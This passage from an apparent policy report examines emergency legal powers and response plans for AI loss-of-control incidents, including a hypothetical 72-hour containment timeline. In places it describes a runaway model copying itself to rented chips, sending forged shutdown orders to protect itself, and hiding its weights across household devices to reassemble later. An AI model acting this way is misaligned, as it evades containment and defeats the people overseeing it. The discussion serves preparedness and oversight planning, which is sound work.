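The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). That same day, Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) reported a further objection from the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, who told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest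 models.

Reynolds's worry is reasonable if the law regulates developers, who could respond by launching their products elsewhere first. It applies less to an emergency power to close data centres, which would rarely affect a developer's decision to sell in Britain, though it might matter more to data centre investors. His remark that no one country could pass such a law also supports an international trigger, though he may not have meant it to. If twenty countries closed sites in response to the same declaration, a company would gain little by avoiding one of them.

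### Where an international trigger would fit

NC12 relies on a British minister's judgment, and an international declaration could support that judgment without replacing it. Of the three things the minister must have grounds to believe, a foreign body would often be better placed to establish two, namely that an AI system caused the trouble and that the risk is catastrophic. The minister would know more about whether anything had compromised British systems. Parliament could add a sentence such as:

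> If the Council declares a Tier 2 AI emergency and names an AI system, the Secretary of State has reasonable grounds to believe that the system is causing the compromise and that it poses a catastrophic risk.

The minister would then need to show only that something had compromised a British system. Even that may be too much to require if copies of the model are spreading quickly, so the clause should also cover systems the model is likely to compromise soon.

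The American proposals leave the finding of danger to national officials too. PYMNTS reported that one House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security throttle rogue AI systems. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three broader proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

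Blocking a model's release most resembles a freeze on training, because both target systems the public doesn't yet have. Neither stops a copy already running in a rented data centre. An American activation law would need to add the power to stop running copies and specify who could order the operator to turn off the generators.

The simplest way to add an international trigger to these bills would be to attach it to the regulator's decision to block a model. A declaration could require the regulator to decide within 24 hours whether the named system posed a serious danger to the United States. An American official would still make the finding, which would avoid the most serious constitutional doubt about the role of outside bodies.

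The four orders don't all need the same trigger. A freeze on new training could begin with the declaration, subject to a short cancellation window, because it would cost most companies little or nothing for the first few days. A run could be suspended once a national official had confirmed that the danger came from that run or its method. Limits on a named model need similar confirmation, with enough time to decide which customers must keep their service. For a site shutdown, the official should also have to identify the building, name the services that would fail, and explain why disconnecting the network would not be enough.

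## Response plans that put the powers into practice

Suppose a minister signs a valid shutdown order at one o'clock on a Saturday morning. An assistant emails it to the address on the data centre's website, and somebody in the sales department opens it on Monday. Even if the night technician sees it sooner, he can't tell whether it is genuine, and his job is to keep the machines running. The model therefore runs all weekend, even though the minister had the legal power to stop it.

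A *response plan*, often called a playbook, is a written and rehearsed set of instructions for who does what, and in what order, once an emergency begins. In the Friday-night case, the official got authority from the activation law, but got the telephone numbers and the draft order from a response plan. Most of a response plan doesn't need a vote in parliament, so a government could write that part before it has an activation law.

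### What to settle in advance

Somebody has to be available to answer the telephone at any hour. Staffing one desk day and night takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time employees, allowing for leave and sickness. A ministry can share the desk with its existing cyber or flood team. Large data centres already have people on site overnight, but those people need permission to act on an order without waiting for a director. Wilkinson and colleagues want AI companies to expand their emergency channels with governments, and want similar arrangements for energy and telecommunications companies. They studied the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry attack and COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues observe that in all three cases, officials built such channels during the crisis instead of beforehand.

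The person who answers must also be able to check that the order is real. AI systems can imitate a minister's voice, and a runaway model might send false orders to protect itself or to disable the computers searching for it. The simplest defence is to hang up and ring back on a number from a printed list. A digital signature is stronger proof if the operator has installed and tested the software that checks it. For an order as drastic as closing a building, a second official should confirm it on a separate line.

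Governments often don't specify which agency is in charge. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and, if possible, the office within it. They found that no body in Britain is responsible for working out which capabilities government departments would need in an AI crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues would give AI safety institutes a formal role in crisis response because the institutes have the expertise and existing agreements with developers. But the institutes are mostly research bodies, and companies might share less information with an institute that also issued shutdown orders. It may be better for the ministry that handles other civil emergencies to lead, with the institute's experts advising it.

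*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends different responses to accidents and adversarial incidents. In an accident, many AI agents might compete for resources faster than people can follow. For accidents, the paper recommends *circuit breakers*, automatic cut-outs that staff can quickly reset, like the trading halts that stock exchanges use in a crash. In an adversarial incident, where a system works against attempts to stop it, officials would take increasingly severe measures. They would first isolate particular machines, then shut down groups of data centres or parts of the network. They would cut off power on a large scale only to prevent an even greater catastrophe. Each measure would need authorisation and would stay in place until officials had verified that the threat was gone.

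In the first hours, nobody may know which kind of incident it is, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he doesn't explain how to tell. Planners should therefore start with steps that suit both kinds, such as cutting suspect machines off from the network. He also suggests that a measure becomes justified once the incident has done roughly as much damage as the measure would do. This helps prevent overreaction, but it could make officials wait too long. They should instead compare the damage a measure would do with the damage it would prevent, which may be far greater than the damage so far.

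Hospitals, ambulance dispatchers, waterworks and payment systems need protection from the response as well as from the model. The plan should list the data centres they depend on and the backups they would use. If the model is acting against its operators, even a hospital exempt from the shutdown can't keep using it. The exemption should preserve the hospital's electricity, network connection and other software while staff switch to a fallback. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise severe measures if they know the harm will be manageable. A tested backup for the ambulance service could therefore make a minister more willing to sign a shutdown order.

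Officials can draft the first public message in advance, leaving blanks for the services affected, what people should do and the time of the next update. They should leave out the cause until investigators have established it. Wilkinson and colleagues think disputes over the origin of COVID-19 and politicised arguments about expertise made international cooperation harder. They recommend joint investigations so that allied governments can give the same account, and exercises in which officials practise explaining an AI crisis to the public.

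Finally, the plan has to cover the handover to recovery. Gruetzemacher adds a stage he calls *threat neutralization* between containing a system and restoring services. If officials reconnect everything while a copy survives, they will have to contain the system again. He therefore suggests that machines restart in a restricted "safe mode" and stay in it until technicians have checked them. The plan should name the person who can certify that a machine is clean, and a recovery leader who will be rested when recovery begins.

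### How prepared governments are

China has gone further than most countries in fitting AI into its existing emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response, and rebuilding. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas for mass monitoring and prevention. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued the final version of its emergency guide for generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends what companies should do in each phase.

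A company that follows the guide would automatically monitor its models' inputs and outputs, respond quickly to problems and review its response afterwards. But Zhang and colleagues judge that China's current rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes is still underdeveloped. They propose that developers commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. Chinese officials would still need a response plan, which is closer to a fire escape, in case those measures failed.

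Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how the US federal government could better detect and prepare for urgent AI threats, including loss of control. According to The Future Society, there is still no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. An international declaration could supply the missing threshold, though only for incidents serious enough to reach the declaring body.

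Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Detection currently depends on pre-release tests and monitoring by developers, with little independent checking. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use. Even a good response plan could therefore start too late if it begins with a declaration.

RAND has also rehearsed top-level decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise in which participants acted as the senior committee of the US National Security Council. Every exercise in the series presents participants with an acute national or economic security crisis. Such exercises help leaders practise making hard choices under pressure, but a government also needs routine drills, such as phoning forty data centres at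 three in the morning to see how many answer. Britain's rejected amendment NC12 would have required drills of roughly this second kind.

The best available comparison between countries is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assessed 24 countries from public information up to the end of August 2026. Around 40% of them (nine or ten) had "relatively stable arrangements" for responding to AI incidents. To qualify, a country needed an emergency plan that covers AI and officials who had held an AI exercise or handled a real incident since 2024. Some of the nine or ten may therefore never have held an exercise. Some lower-rated countries also have plans, but the assessment doesn't count plans or exercises separately.

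Cooperation across borders was weaker. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had both joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario and either agreed to share information or issued joint warnings with foreign partners. About a fifth had arrangements for suspending or withdrawing AI systems, or for humans to take over from them, and had also recently restricted a system. In this sample, experience of using such powers seems to be rarer than emergency plans.

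These shares are probably higher than the worldwide figures. The World Internet Conference chose the countries partly because they publish enough information to assess, and 13 of the 24 are high-income. But it counted only arrangements it could find in public sources, so a government with a secret plan would have scored too low.

### What the capability pilot found

The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues offers governments with limited money a method for deciding which parts of a plan to prepare first. The team defined each capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing models that are already in use, and assessed capabilities against scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each capability and scenario, raters asked whether the capability would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and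 whether anything else could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects.

Coordination was useful in most scenarios. Mobilizing government institutions and acting jointly with other countries both ranked at or near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities likely to stop the crisis with tolerable side effects. Under it, mobilizing institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing models already in use qualified in 32%, the highest share. Coordination is therefore a sensible first investment because it is cheap and widely useful, but a government that invested only in coordination would have no way to switch off AI systems.

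The raters thought governments would have to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities beforehand. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once, which is very demanding. If each has a 90% chance of working when needed, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 work is 0.9¹², or about 28%. At 99% each, it rises to 89%. Real failures wouldn't be independent, because one broken network or exhausted team could disable several capabilities together.

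The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, and the research team did the rating itself. The team chose scenarios for variety and severity, not likelihood, so a capability that is decisive in 32% of them isn't necessarily decisive in 32% of probable crises. The researchers aren't strongly confident in the results. Their suggestion that an incomplete set of capabilities may be worth nothing seems too pessimistic, since a country that can't find dormant copies of a model still benefits from disconnecting the active ones.

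### The first 72 hours

A hypothetical mid-sized country has 40 large data centres and no leading AI developer. At 02:00 on a Saturday, the declaring body announces a Tier 2 emergency. The declaration names Model X, the trillion-weight model described earlier, and states that the model is acting against its operators. Under the country's activation law, reporting starts automatically, but the minister has to confirm any order to stop running the model.

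| Hours after declaration | Step | Needs | Could fail because |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The duty officer rings the declaring body back to verify the declaration | Plan | The desk is empty or the number is out of date |
| 0:20 | The officer calls the lead agency, the minister, the deputy and the technical team | Plan | Two ministries each expect the other to lead |
| 0:30 | The officer alerts all 40 operators, whose reporting duty has already begun | Legal power | Some operators gave only an office number |
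| 1:30 | The minister confirms the order to stop running Model X | Legal power | Neither the minister nor the deputy answers |
| 2:00 | The government publishes its first message | Plan | An official guesses at the cause and has to retract it |
| 6:00 | 38 operators have reported; one has found 96 chips rented with stolen cards | Legal power | Small providers have no search tools |
| 6:30 | That operator disconnects the servers but leaves them switched on | Legal power | The model has already copied itself elsewhere |
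| 7:30 | The lead agency sends other countries a description of the model's traffic | Legal power | Lawyers disagree about who may receive company data |
| 12:00 | A second team takes over | Plan | There is no second team |
| 14:00 | A technician disconnects one tenant's machines in a shared building | Legal power | The owner doesn't know which machines are the tenant's |
| 24:00 to 48:00 | Operators search for dormant copies | Legal power | Encryption hides the files |
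| 48:00 to 72:00 | Operators restart cleaned servers in a restricted mode | Both | A customer insists on restarting early |
| 72:00 | The recovery leader takes over | Plan | Nobody has listed what is still disconnected |

The first two steps need no legal power, but a failure in either delays everything officials do afterwards. If the duty desk were unstaffed at night, the reporting duty would still apply, but few operators would know about it.

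The minister's decision is the next likely delay. An activation law might pass the decision to a deputy after six hours, but the plan should aim for an answer much sooner. Over a ten-gigabit connection, Model X's two terabytes of weights take about 27 minutes to transfer. In six hours, a single copy could send 13 more, one after another, if it had found enough chips to run them. The officer therefore calls the minister and the deputy at the same time. Both already have a draft order, and the technical team sends them a one-page summary of the evidence.

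The 96 chips found at hour six are enough for three copies. Disconnecting them is fairly easy, because one company controls the servers and nobody else is using them. The shared building at hour 14 is harder, because a shell company rents a locked cage there and the ambulance service runs its dispatch system on another floor. If the owner has an up-to-date plan of the building, a technician can unplug the cage in a few minutes. Without one, officials must either close the building, forcing the ambulance service onto a backup it may never have tested, or leave the copy running while they trace cables.

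This country can't give the developer orders, because the developer is abroad. Mengesha and colleagues note that cutting off computing is easier where the computing is located, so a host country can stop copies of the model that the developer's own government can't reach. But its officials may know little about how the model behaves or how to recognise its traffic. They need a standing arrangement to get that information from the developer or its government within hours. Wilkinson and colleagues propose rapid-response teams of experts from allied countries, perhaps run by the network of AI safety institutes. Such a team could join the technical work remotely on the first morning, provided the law already lets foreign experts see the companies' data.

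The search for dormant copies is the step least likely to succeed completely. Gruetzemacher imagines a model that splits its weights across many household devices and leaves behind a small program that scans the news and reassembles the model when it finds reports that governments are relaxing their measures. This is speculative, and the reassembled model would run very slowly, but it is still a reason to restart servers in small groups and watch each group for a few hours before reconnecting the next. Officials might also announce each restart only after it has worked.

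At hour 72, the recovery leader receives a list with three entries: technicians are holding as evidence the 12 servers that contained the 96 chips, the rented cage is still disconnected, and two of the 40 operators have never reported. Somebody should visit those two operators first.

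## Oversight, court challenge and ending the powers

At hour 72 in the hypothetical country, a rented cage of servers is still disconnected and every large computing company is still reporting. Measures like these can end when the international declaration ends, when a national minister or parliament cancels them, when a date set in the law passes, or when a court quashes the order. If an activation law provides only for the first of these, the country can't lift its own restrictions until a foreign council agrees that the emergency is over everywhere.

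### When the declaration outlasts the danger

Switzerland ended its special situation on 1 April 2022, thirteen months before the WHO ended its COVID-19 emergency on 5 May 2023. The gap did no harm because Swiss law let the Federal Council decide when the special situation ended. Had the Swiss powers lasted as long as the WHO's emergency, the Council would have held them for another year without needing them. The WHO's polio emergency is a more extreme case, since it has continued for over a decade while most countries have had no polio.

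The WHO had good reasons for both decisions. A body responsible for the whole world has to consider the worst-affected places, and its members will probably get more blame for ending an emergency too early than too late. An AI council would be in the same position. Suppose the hypothetical country disconnects its last known copy of Model X on day nine, while three other countries are still finding copies. The council sensibly renews its declaration for another thirty days. The country still has reason to keep its reporting duty, because a copy could return, but much less reason to keep data centres closed. Only someone in that country can make that judgment for each measure.

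The council might also make the opposite mistake and end the declaration while one country still has copies running in its hospitals. The law could let the minister continue the measures for seven days after a written finding of danger within the country, which would give parliament time to vote.

### Why American emergencies last for decades

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 partly to end perpetual states of emergency. *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act* (Elsea, Sykes and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways an emergency can end. It lapses after one year unless the president publishes a renewal notice. The president can also end it sooner, and Congress can end it by joint resolution. The Act requires each house to meet every six months to consider such a resolution, but Congress had never done so before 2019.

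The emergency President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. Elsea and colleagues counted 36 national emergencies in July 2020. According to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Our national non-emergencies, or A Panegyric to Orwell*, Justice Elena Kagan put the number at 43 during a Supreme Court hearing in December 2024. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* later put it at 48.

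A US president can renew a national emergency just by publishing a notice, but Congress usually needs two-thirds of each house to end one, because the president can veto its resolution. In March 2019 Congress passed a resolution to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, with the Senate voting 59 to 41. Trump vetoed it, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short of two-thirds, so the emergency continued. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but only because President Biden signed the resolution.

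Many of the old emergencies also continue because other measures depend on them. Most are the legal basis for sanctions, so a president who let one lapse would lift the sanctions too. An AI emergency could last for the same reason. If officials came to rely on the emergency reports for ordinary supervision, they would have a motive to keep renewing the emergency long after Model X was gone. Legislators should use ordinary law for any duty they want to be permanent.

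Some American lawmakers want to reverse the default through the ARTICLE ONE Act, which would end a national emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. According to *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, by the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, the bill cleared House and Senate committees in December 2024 with a single vote against, but nobody had reintroduced it in the next Congress at the time of writing. If this rule had applied in 2019, the border emergency would have ended without a veto fight, because the president didn't have the majority in Congress he would have needed to continue it.

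In Kentucky, a governor's disaster orders expire after thirty days unless the legislature extends them, and sixteen states have shifted emergency powers from governors to legislatures (Schwab 2026). In September 2021, Kentucky's legislature used its new role to extend the COVID-19 state of emergency into January but end the statewide mask rule for schools.

### British powers that lapse within days

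Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 has much stricter time limits. Part 2 lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Human welfare includes health services and supplies of money, food, water and energy, so an AI agent disabling hospitals or payment systems could well qualify. The regulations must be urgent, necessary and proportionate, and ministers can use them only if existing law might be too slow or ineffective.

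Ministers must lay the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even approved regulations lapse thirty days after ministers made them. Ministers may then make new ones, which also need approval. If Parliament is away, its presiding officers must recall it within days. Courts can quash the regulations for breaching human rights, as they can other secondary legislation.

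But this Act is no substitute for an activation law. Someone would have to write the regulations during the emergency, and the longest prison term those regulations could set for a company's directors is three months. The Act also doesn't require data centres to install shutdown equipment or rehearse using it.

Strict limits on one emergency law achieve little if ministers can use a more convenient one. No British government used Part 2 in the Act's first twenty years, not even for COVID-19. Ministers imposed England's first lockdown on 26 March 2020 under a public health Act that gave Parliament 28 days to approve urgent regulations, not counting recesses. The Commons first voted on the lockdown in early May, almost six weeks after it began.

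NC12, the shutdown clause that MPs proposed for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would have let Parliament debate a shutdown but not end it. According to the text published by UK Parliament, the Secretary of State would have had to report the order and the reasons for it within seven days, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The clause required no vote and set no expiry date for a shutdown.

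NC12 provided a special route to the High Court only when officials closed premises or turned systems off themselves. They then had to give the company written notice and tell it that it could apply to the court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, add new ones, or order compensation. An operator who obeyed the minister's order at once would have had to seek ordinary judicial review, in which English courts seldom award damages. A company that waited for officials to intervene therefore had a better chance of compensation than one that cooperated.

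| Law | If nobody acts | Who can keep the powers going | Who can end them early |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Emergencies Act | Emergency ends after one year | The president alone | The president, or Congress subject to a veto |
| Kentucky's disaster law | Orders end after 30 days | The legislature | The governor or the legislature |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Regulations end seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament | Both Houses, for up to 30 days in total; then ministers must make new regulations | Ministers, or both Houses by resolution |
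| NC12 (proposed) | Shutdown continues | Nobody needs to act | The minister; the High Court in some cases |

### Would an activation law make emergencies normal?

Frazier (2026) warns in a Cato Institute paper, *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, that growing concern about catastrophic or existential risks from AI could make it normal for state and federal officials to use emergency powers before any emergency occurs.

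Fear of a future catastrophe persists because a year without one doesn't show that the next will be safe. An official who treats the risk itself as the emergency can therefore always find grounds to act. Each use of emergency powers also makes the next look more ordinary. An activation law might make this worse by giving ministers a ready-made set of powers and an international declaration to justify using them.

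The complaint that governments stretch emergency law to cover AI predates the current alarm. The Hill's opinion piece *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn’t intelligent* accused President Biden of abusing the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, in his 2023 order on AI. The order's requirement to report large training runs was mild, but Biden used a wartime law to impose it without asking Congress.

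State officials are also acting on incidents well short of a catastrophe. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products and cases of AI agents defeating security protocols among the reasons for Governor Newsom's new safety rules. These incidents are good reasons for safety rules but would be weaker reasons for closing data centres, and a carelessly written emergency law might treat them as grounds for both.

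The main argument for passing emergency laws in advance is that governments without a suitable law improvise, and improvised powers have fewer limits. The legal scholar Saikrishna Prakash, quoted in The Fulcrum, distinguishes emergency laws passed before a crisis from those passed after one, such as the Patriot Act. Legislators writing beforehand don't know which company or party the law will hurt. Rasser (2026) applies this reasoning to AI in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. He wants Congress to create a narrow emergency power with written findings, strict time limits, proportionate remedies and court review. The government would carry the burden of proof, and its orders would lapse if it missed a deadline.

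The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models gives both sides some support. It fits Frazier's fear well, because the government cut off customers worldwide although no catastrophe had happened and the company disputed the danger. But the government did this without an AI emergency law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The letter cited an export rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, although the order covered foreign nationals from every country. It also cited a provision for interim controls on emerging technology. The export statute doesn't depend on a declared emergency, so the order wasn't subject even to the weak annual renewal requirement in the National Emergencies Act.

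Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was valid. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls its legal backing novel and uncertain. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the authority plausible but describes the order as a "standardless export letter" and calls on Congress to set standards and a process. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process. A company in its position would prefer rules to a surprise letter, but its support suggests that industry would not necessarily oppose a well-written power.

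The courts had little time to help. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Anthropic's models, sued on 23 June, eleven days after the order, and asked a federal judge to vacate it, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion told the court that losing access was making its business less viable, according to Rasser. Such challenges are difficult because the export statute excludes most decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or broke the Constitution. A week after Legion sued, the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The order ended through negotiation, not because the law required it to end then.

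Rasser's scheme would have changed the first few days most. An expert agency would have had 72 hours to check the claimed bypass, and would then have issued a temporary order if the danger was real. He argues that 72 hours is enough because the agency would be testing one specific claim about a model it had already examined. If the agency had confirmed Anthropic's finding that other publicly available models could do the same thing, it might have required only a patch and monitoring. The thirty-day deadline for its full written decision would have mattered less, because the June order lasted eighteen days.

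A weakness in the reply to Frazier is that Congress wrote the National Emergencies Act in advance, in calm conditions, to restrain the use of emergency powers, and the number of emergencies grew anyway. Goitein finds surprisingly little abuse of the Act's powers before 2019, apart from some uses of the sanctions law, so for four decades the main restraint may have been presidents' own habits. Advance drafting restrains a government only if the powers expire unless renewed and officials can't avoid the limits by using another law. If an activation law meets both conditions, the case for it seems to me stronger than the case for leaving ministers to improvise.

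### Rules for the draft

Each measure should have its own lapse date, with more disruptive measures lapsing sooner. Reporting could last thirty days, an access restriction fourteen, a compute pause five and a site shutdown three. The periods should run from the national order, so that a renewed international declaration doesn't restart them. A dangerous copy of an AI system shouldn't go back on the network just because a measure has expired, so a judge could separately authorise officials to keep particular machines disconnected while the rest of the building reopened.

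Only the legislature should be able to extend a measure, and it should vote on each measure separately, as Kentucky's did. To stop renewals becoming a habit, the law could require a larger majority for later extensions. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and later ones need 60%. Each extension can last up to three months, which would be far too long for a compute pause, but an AI law could copy the rising majority with shorter periods.

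Before each vote, the government should publish what danger remains in this country, what the measure has achieved and what would allow it to end. "The international emergency continues" shouldn't count as a reason. A statement that two operators have yet to search their machines, for example, would give members something to check at the next vote.

Any company under an order, and any customer who loses a service because of it, should be able to apply to a named court and get a hearing within 48 hours. A hearing held after the measure has expired would not protect the company and would do little to warn the next minister. The measure should stay in force until the judge decides, because otherwise the owner of a runaway system could delay a shutdown by filing a challenge. In return, the government should have to prove its case, with a confidential hearing for details that would help attackers.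 Chachko and Linos, writing in Notice & Comment, defend a test for judging emergency measures on the grounds that courts actively review such measures and clear sunset provisions limit them.

Legislators should also settle the rules on compensation before an emergency. In 1942 British forces destroyed oil installations in Burma to keep them from the advancing Japanese army. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 1964 that the owners were entitled to compensation, but Parliament passed an Act the following year that retrospectively removed that right. American companies couldn't rely on their constitution for compensation either. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment.

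Under a fair rule, the government would compensate uninvolved tenants and operators whether or not the alarm proved false, because they bear a loss for everyone else's safety. The developer of the named system would receive compensation only if an independent review found that the danger hadn't justified the order. Closing a one-gigawatt site for three days would cost its operator about $110 million on the earlier estimate. A minister facing that bill might hesitate to order a closure, so the money should come from a central fund rather than the ministry's budget. The law could limit payments to the cost of idle computing and direct losses, excluding expected profits.

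The law should let officials use the powers only against the declared danger, and not to punish a company for its opinions, win a contract dispute or help a competitor. Londono (2026) warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the American government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. The same clause should make the activation law the only legal basis for an emergency restriction on an AI model, so that a minister who misses a deadline can't start again under export law. Congress could impose such a limit because, as Goitein notes, it can restrict even the president's constitutional powers when it acts within its own.

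## When automatic activation is worth its errors

If emergency measures start on an international declaration without any national decision, a country saves time when the alarm is real and wastes money when it is false. Whether that is a good trade depends on five quantities:

- p, the chance that the declaration is warranted
- H, the harm the measure prevents per day in a real emergency
- C, the cost of the measure per day
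- D, the number of days a national decision would take
- T, the number of days the country needs to cancel a measure after a false alarm

### Acting at once or waiting

In a real emergency, the automatic measure starts D days sooner, and each of those days brings a net gain of H − C. In a false alarm, the country pays C a day for T days. Assume that a government which waits always reaches the right answer, so it pays nothing for false alarms. Automatic effect is then better when

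p(H − C)D > (1 − p)CT

or, rearranged,

H > C[1 + (1 − p)T/(pD)].

Suppose a national decision takes ten days, slightly longer than in the Friday-night case, and a cancellation takes three. If one declaration in five is warranted (p = 0.2), the bracket comes to 1 + (0.8 × 3)/(0.2 × 10) = 2.2, so the measure must prevent more than 2.2 times as much harm per day as it causes. If only one declaration in twenty is warranted (p = 0.05), it must prevent more than 6.7 times as much.

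The ratio of T to D affects these results as much as p does. If a country could decide in one day but still needed three to cancel, the multiple at p = 0.2 would rise from 2.2 to 13. If it took 29 days to decide, as Switzerland did in 2020, the multiple would fall to 1.4. So automatic effect is worth most to countries whose governments decide slowly, and a country with a reliable overnight confirmation procedure gains little from it.

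T may be longer than three days. The American order against Anthropic's models, which may have been a false alarm, lasted eighteen days. With T = 18 and D = 10, the multiples rise to 8.2 at p = 0.2 and 35 at p = 0.05. Officials also tend to plan how to start measures without planning how to stop them. England's Health Protection Agency noted after the 2009 flu pandemic that nobody had developed triggers for stopping actions. An expiry date caps T. A compute pause that lapses after five days can't impose more than five days' costs, even if officials are afraid to cancel it.

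Nobody can estimate p well for AI. Mengesha and colleagues point out that expert timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude, and that disputes over whether a threshold has been crossed can block coordinated action. But the formula can also give the break-even value of p, above which automatic effect is better. If a measure prevents k times as much harm per day as it causes, that value is T/[T + (k − 1)D]. With D = 10 days and T = 3 days, as before, it is 23% for a measure that prevents twice as much harm as it causes, 3.2% for ten times as much and 0.3% for a hundred times. Legislators who disagree about whether p is 10% or 40% can still agree that a measure with a break-even value of 3% should take effect automatically.

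### Why reporting passes the test more easily

The table applies the formula to three measures. It uses the earlier cost estimates for suspending a training run and closing a site, and an assumed reporting cost of $5,000 a day for each of 40 operators.

| Automatic measure | Cost per day | Harm it must prevent per day if p = 0.2 | If p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting by 40 operators | $0.2 million | $0.4 million | $1.3 million |
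| Suspending one 300-megawatt training run | $11 million | $24 million | $74 million |
| Closing a one-gigawatt site | $37 million | $81 million | $248 million |

Reporting by itself doesn't stop a runaway model, so its H is only the value of finding copies sooner. But even at p = 0.05, reporting has to prevent just $1.3 million of harm a day, which seems plausible if the model is disabling hospitals.

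A site shutdown can prevent a lot of harm, but only if the right site closes. Suppose two of the 40 sites are running copies and nobody yet knows which two. Closing all 40 would cost about twenty times as much as closing those two and stop no more copies. An automatic shutdown of every large site would therefore fail the test in most emergencies, even with a fairly high p. A freeze on new training is the exception among compute pauses, because it costs nothing on days when no run was due to start.

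A day of automatic reporting also improves the later decision about a pause, because it can justify a pause that wasn't justified before or show that one isn't needed. Suppose p starts at 0.05, and operators would find traces of the model within a day in 80% of real emergencies and 10% of false alarms. If they find traces, the chance that the emergency is real rises to about 30%, and the multiple for a pause falls from 6.7 to 1.7. If they find none, the chance drops to about 1% and the multiple rises to 27. These detection rates are invented, but any reasonably informative report has this effect.

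### What the comparison leaves out

The formula treats every day of delay as equally harmful, but some harm is irreversible and happens early. If a model copies itself to a hundred hidden machines on the first night, government action on day ten won't undo that. A term, L, can be added to represent permanent loss that only immediate action would prevent. If closing the one-gigawatt site prevented just enough daily harm to cover the cost of closure, L would have to exceed $2.1 billion at p = 0.05 for automatic activation to be worthwhile. A large cyberattack could plausibly cause that much damage.

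This reasoning can justify almost anything, because advocates of a measure can always imagine a larger loss. The declaring body should therefore have to explain how action in the first few days would prevent the loss. False alarms can cause irreversible harm too, such as bankruptcies.

Errors are also correlated across countries. When governments decide separately, some will probably reject a false alarm, and companies there can serve customers from countries that don't. If twenty countries with automatic clauses each closed a one-gigawatt site for three days, the operators alone would lose about $2.2 billion, and customers' fallback sites abroad might be closed too. C therefore rises with the number of participating countries, but so does H, because a runaway model can run in fewer places. Reporting avoids most of this problem, since forty thousand unnecessary reports don't take any service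 offline.

Finally, the formula leaves out the political effects of a false alarm. If a false alarm closes a country's data centres, its parliament may repeal the activation law, leaving the country without one when a real emergency comes. This risk would be hard to express in dollars, but it is another reason to keep the first automatic measures cheap.

### Reluctance to declare

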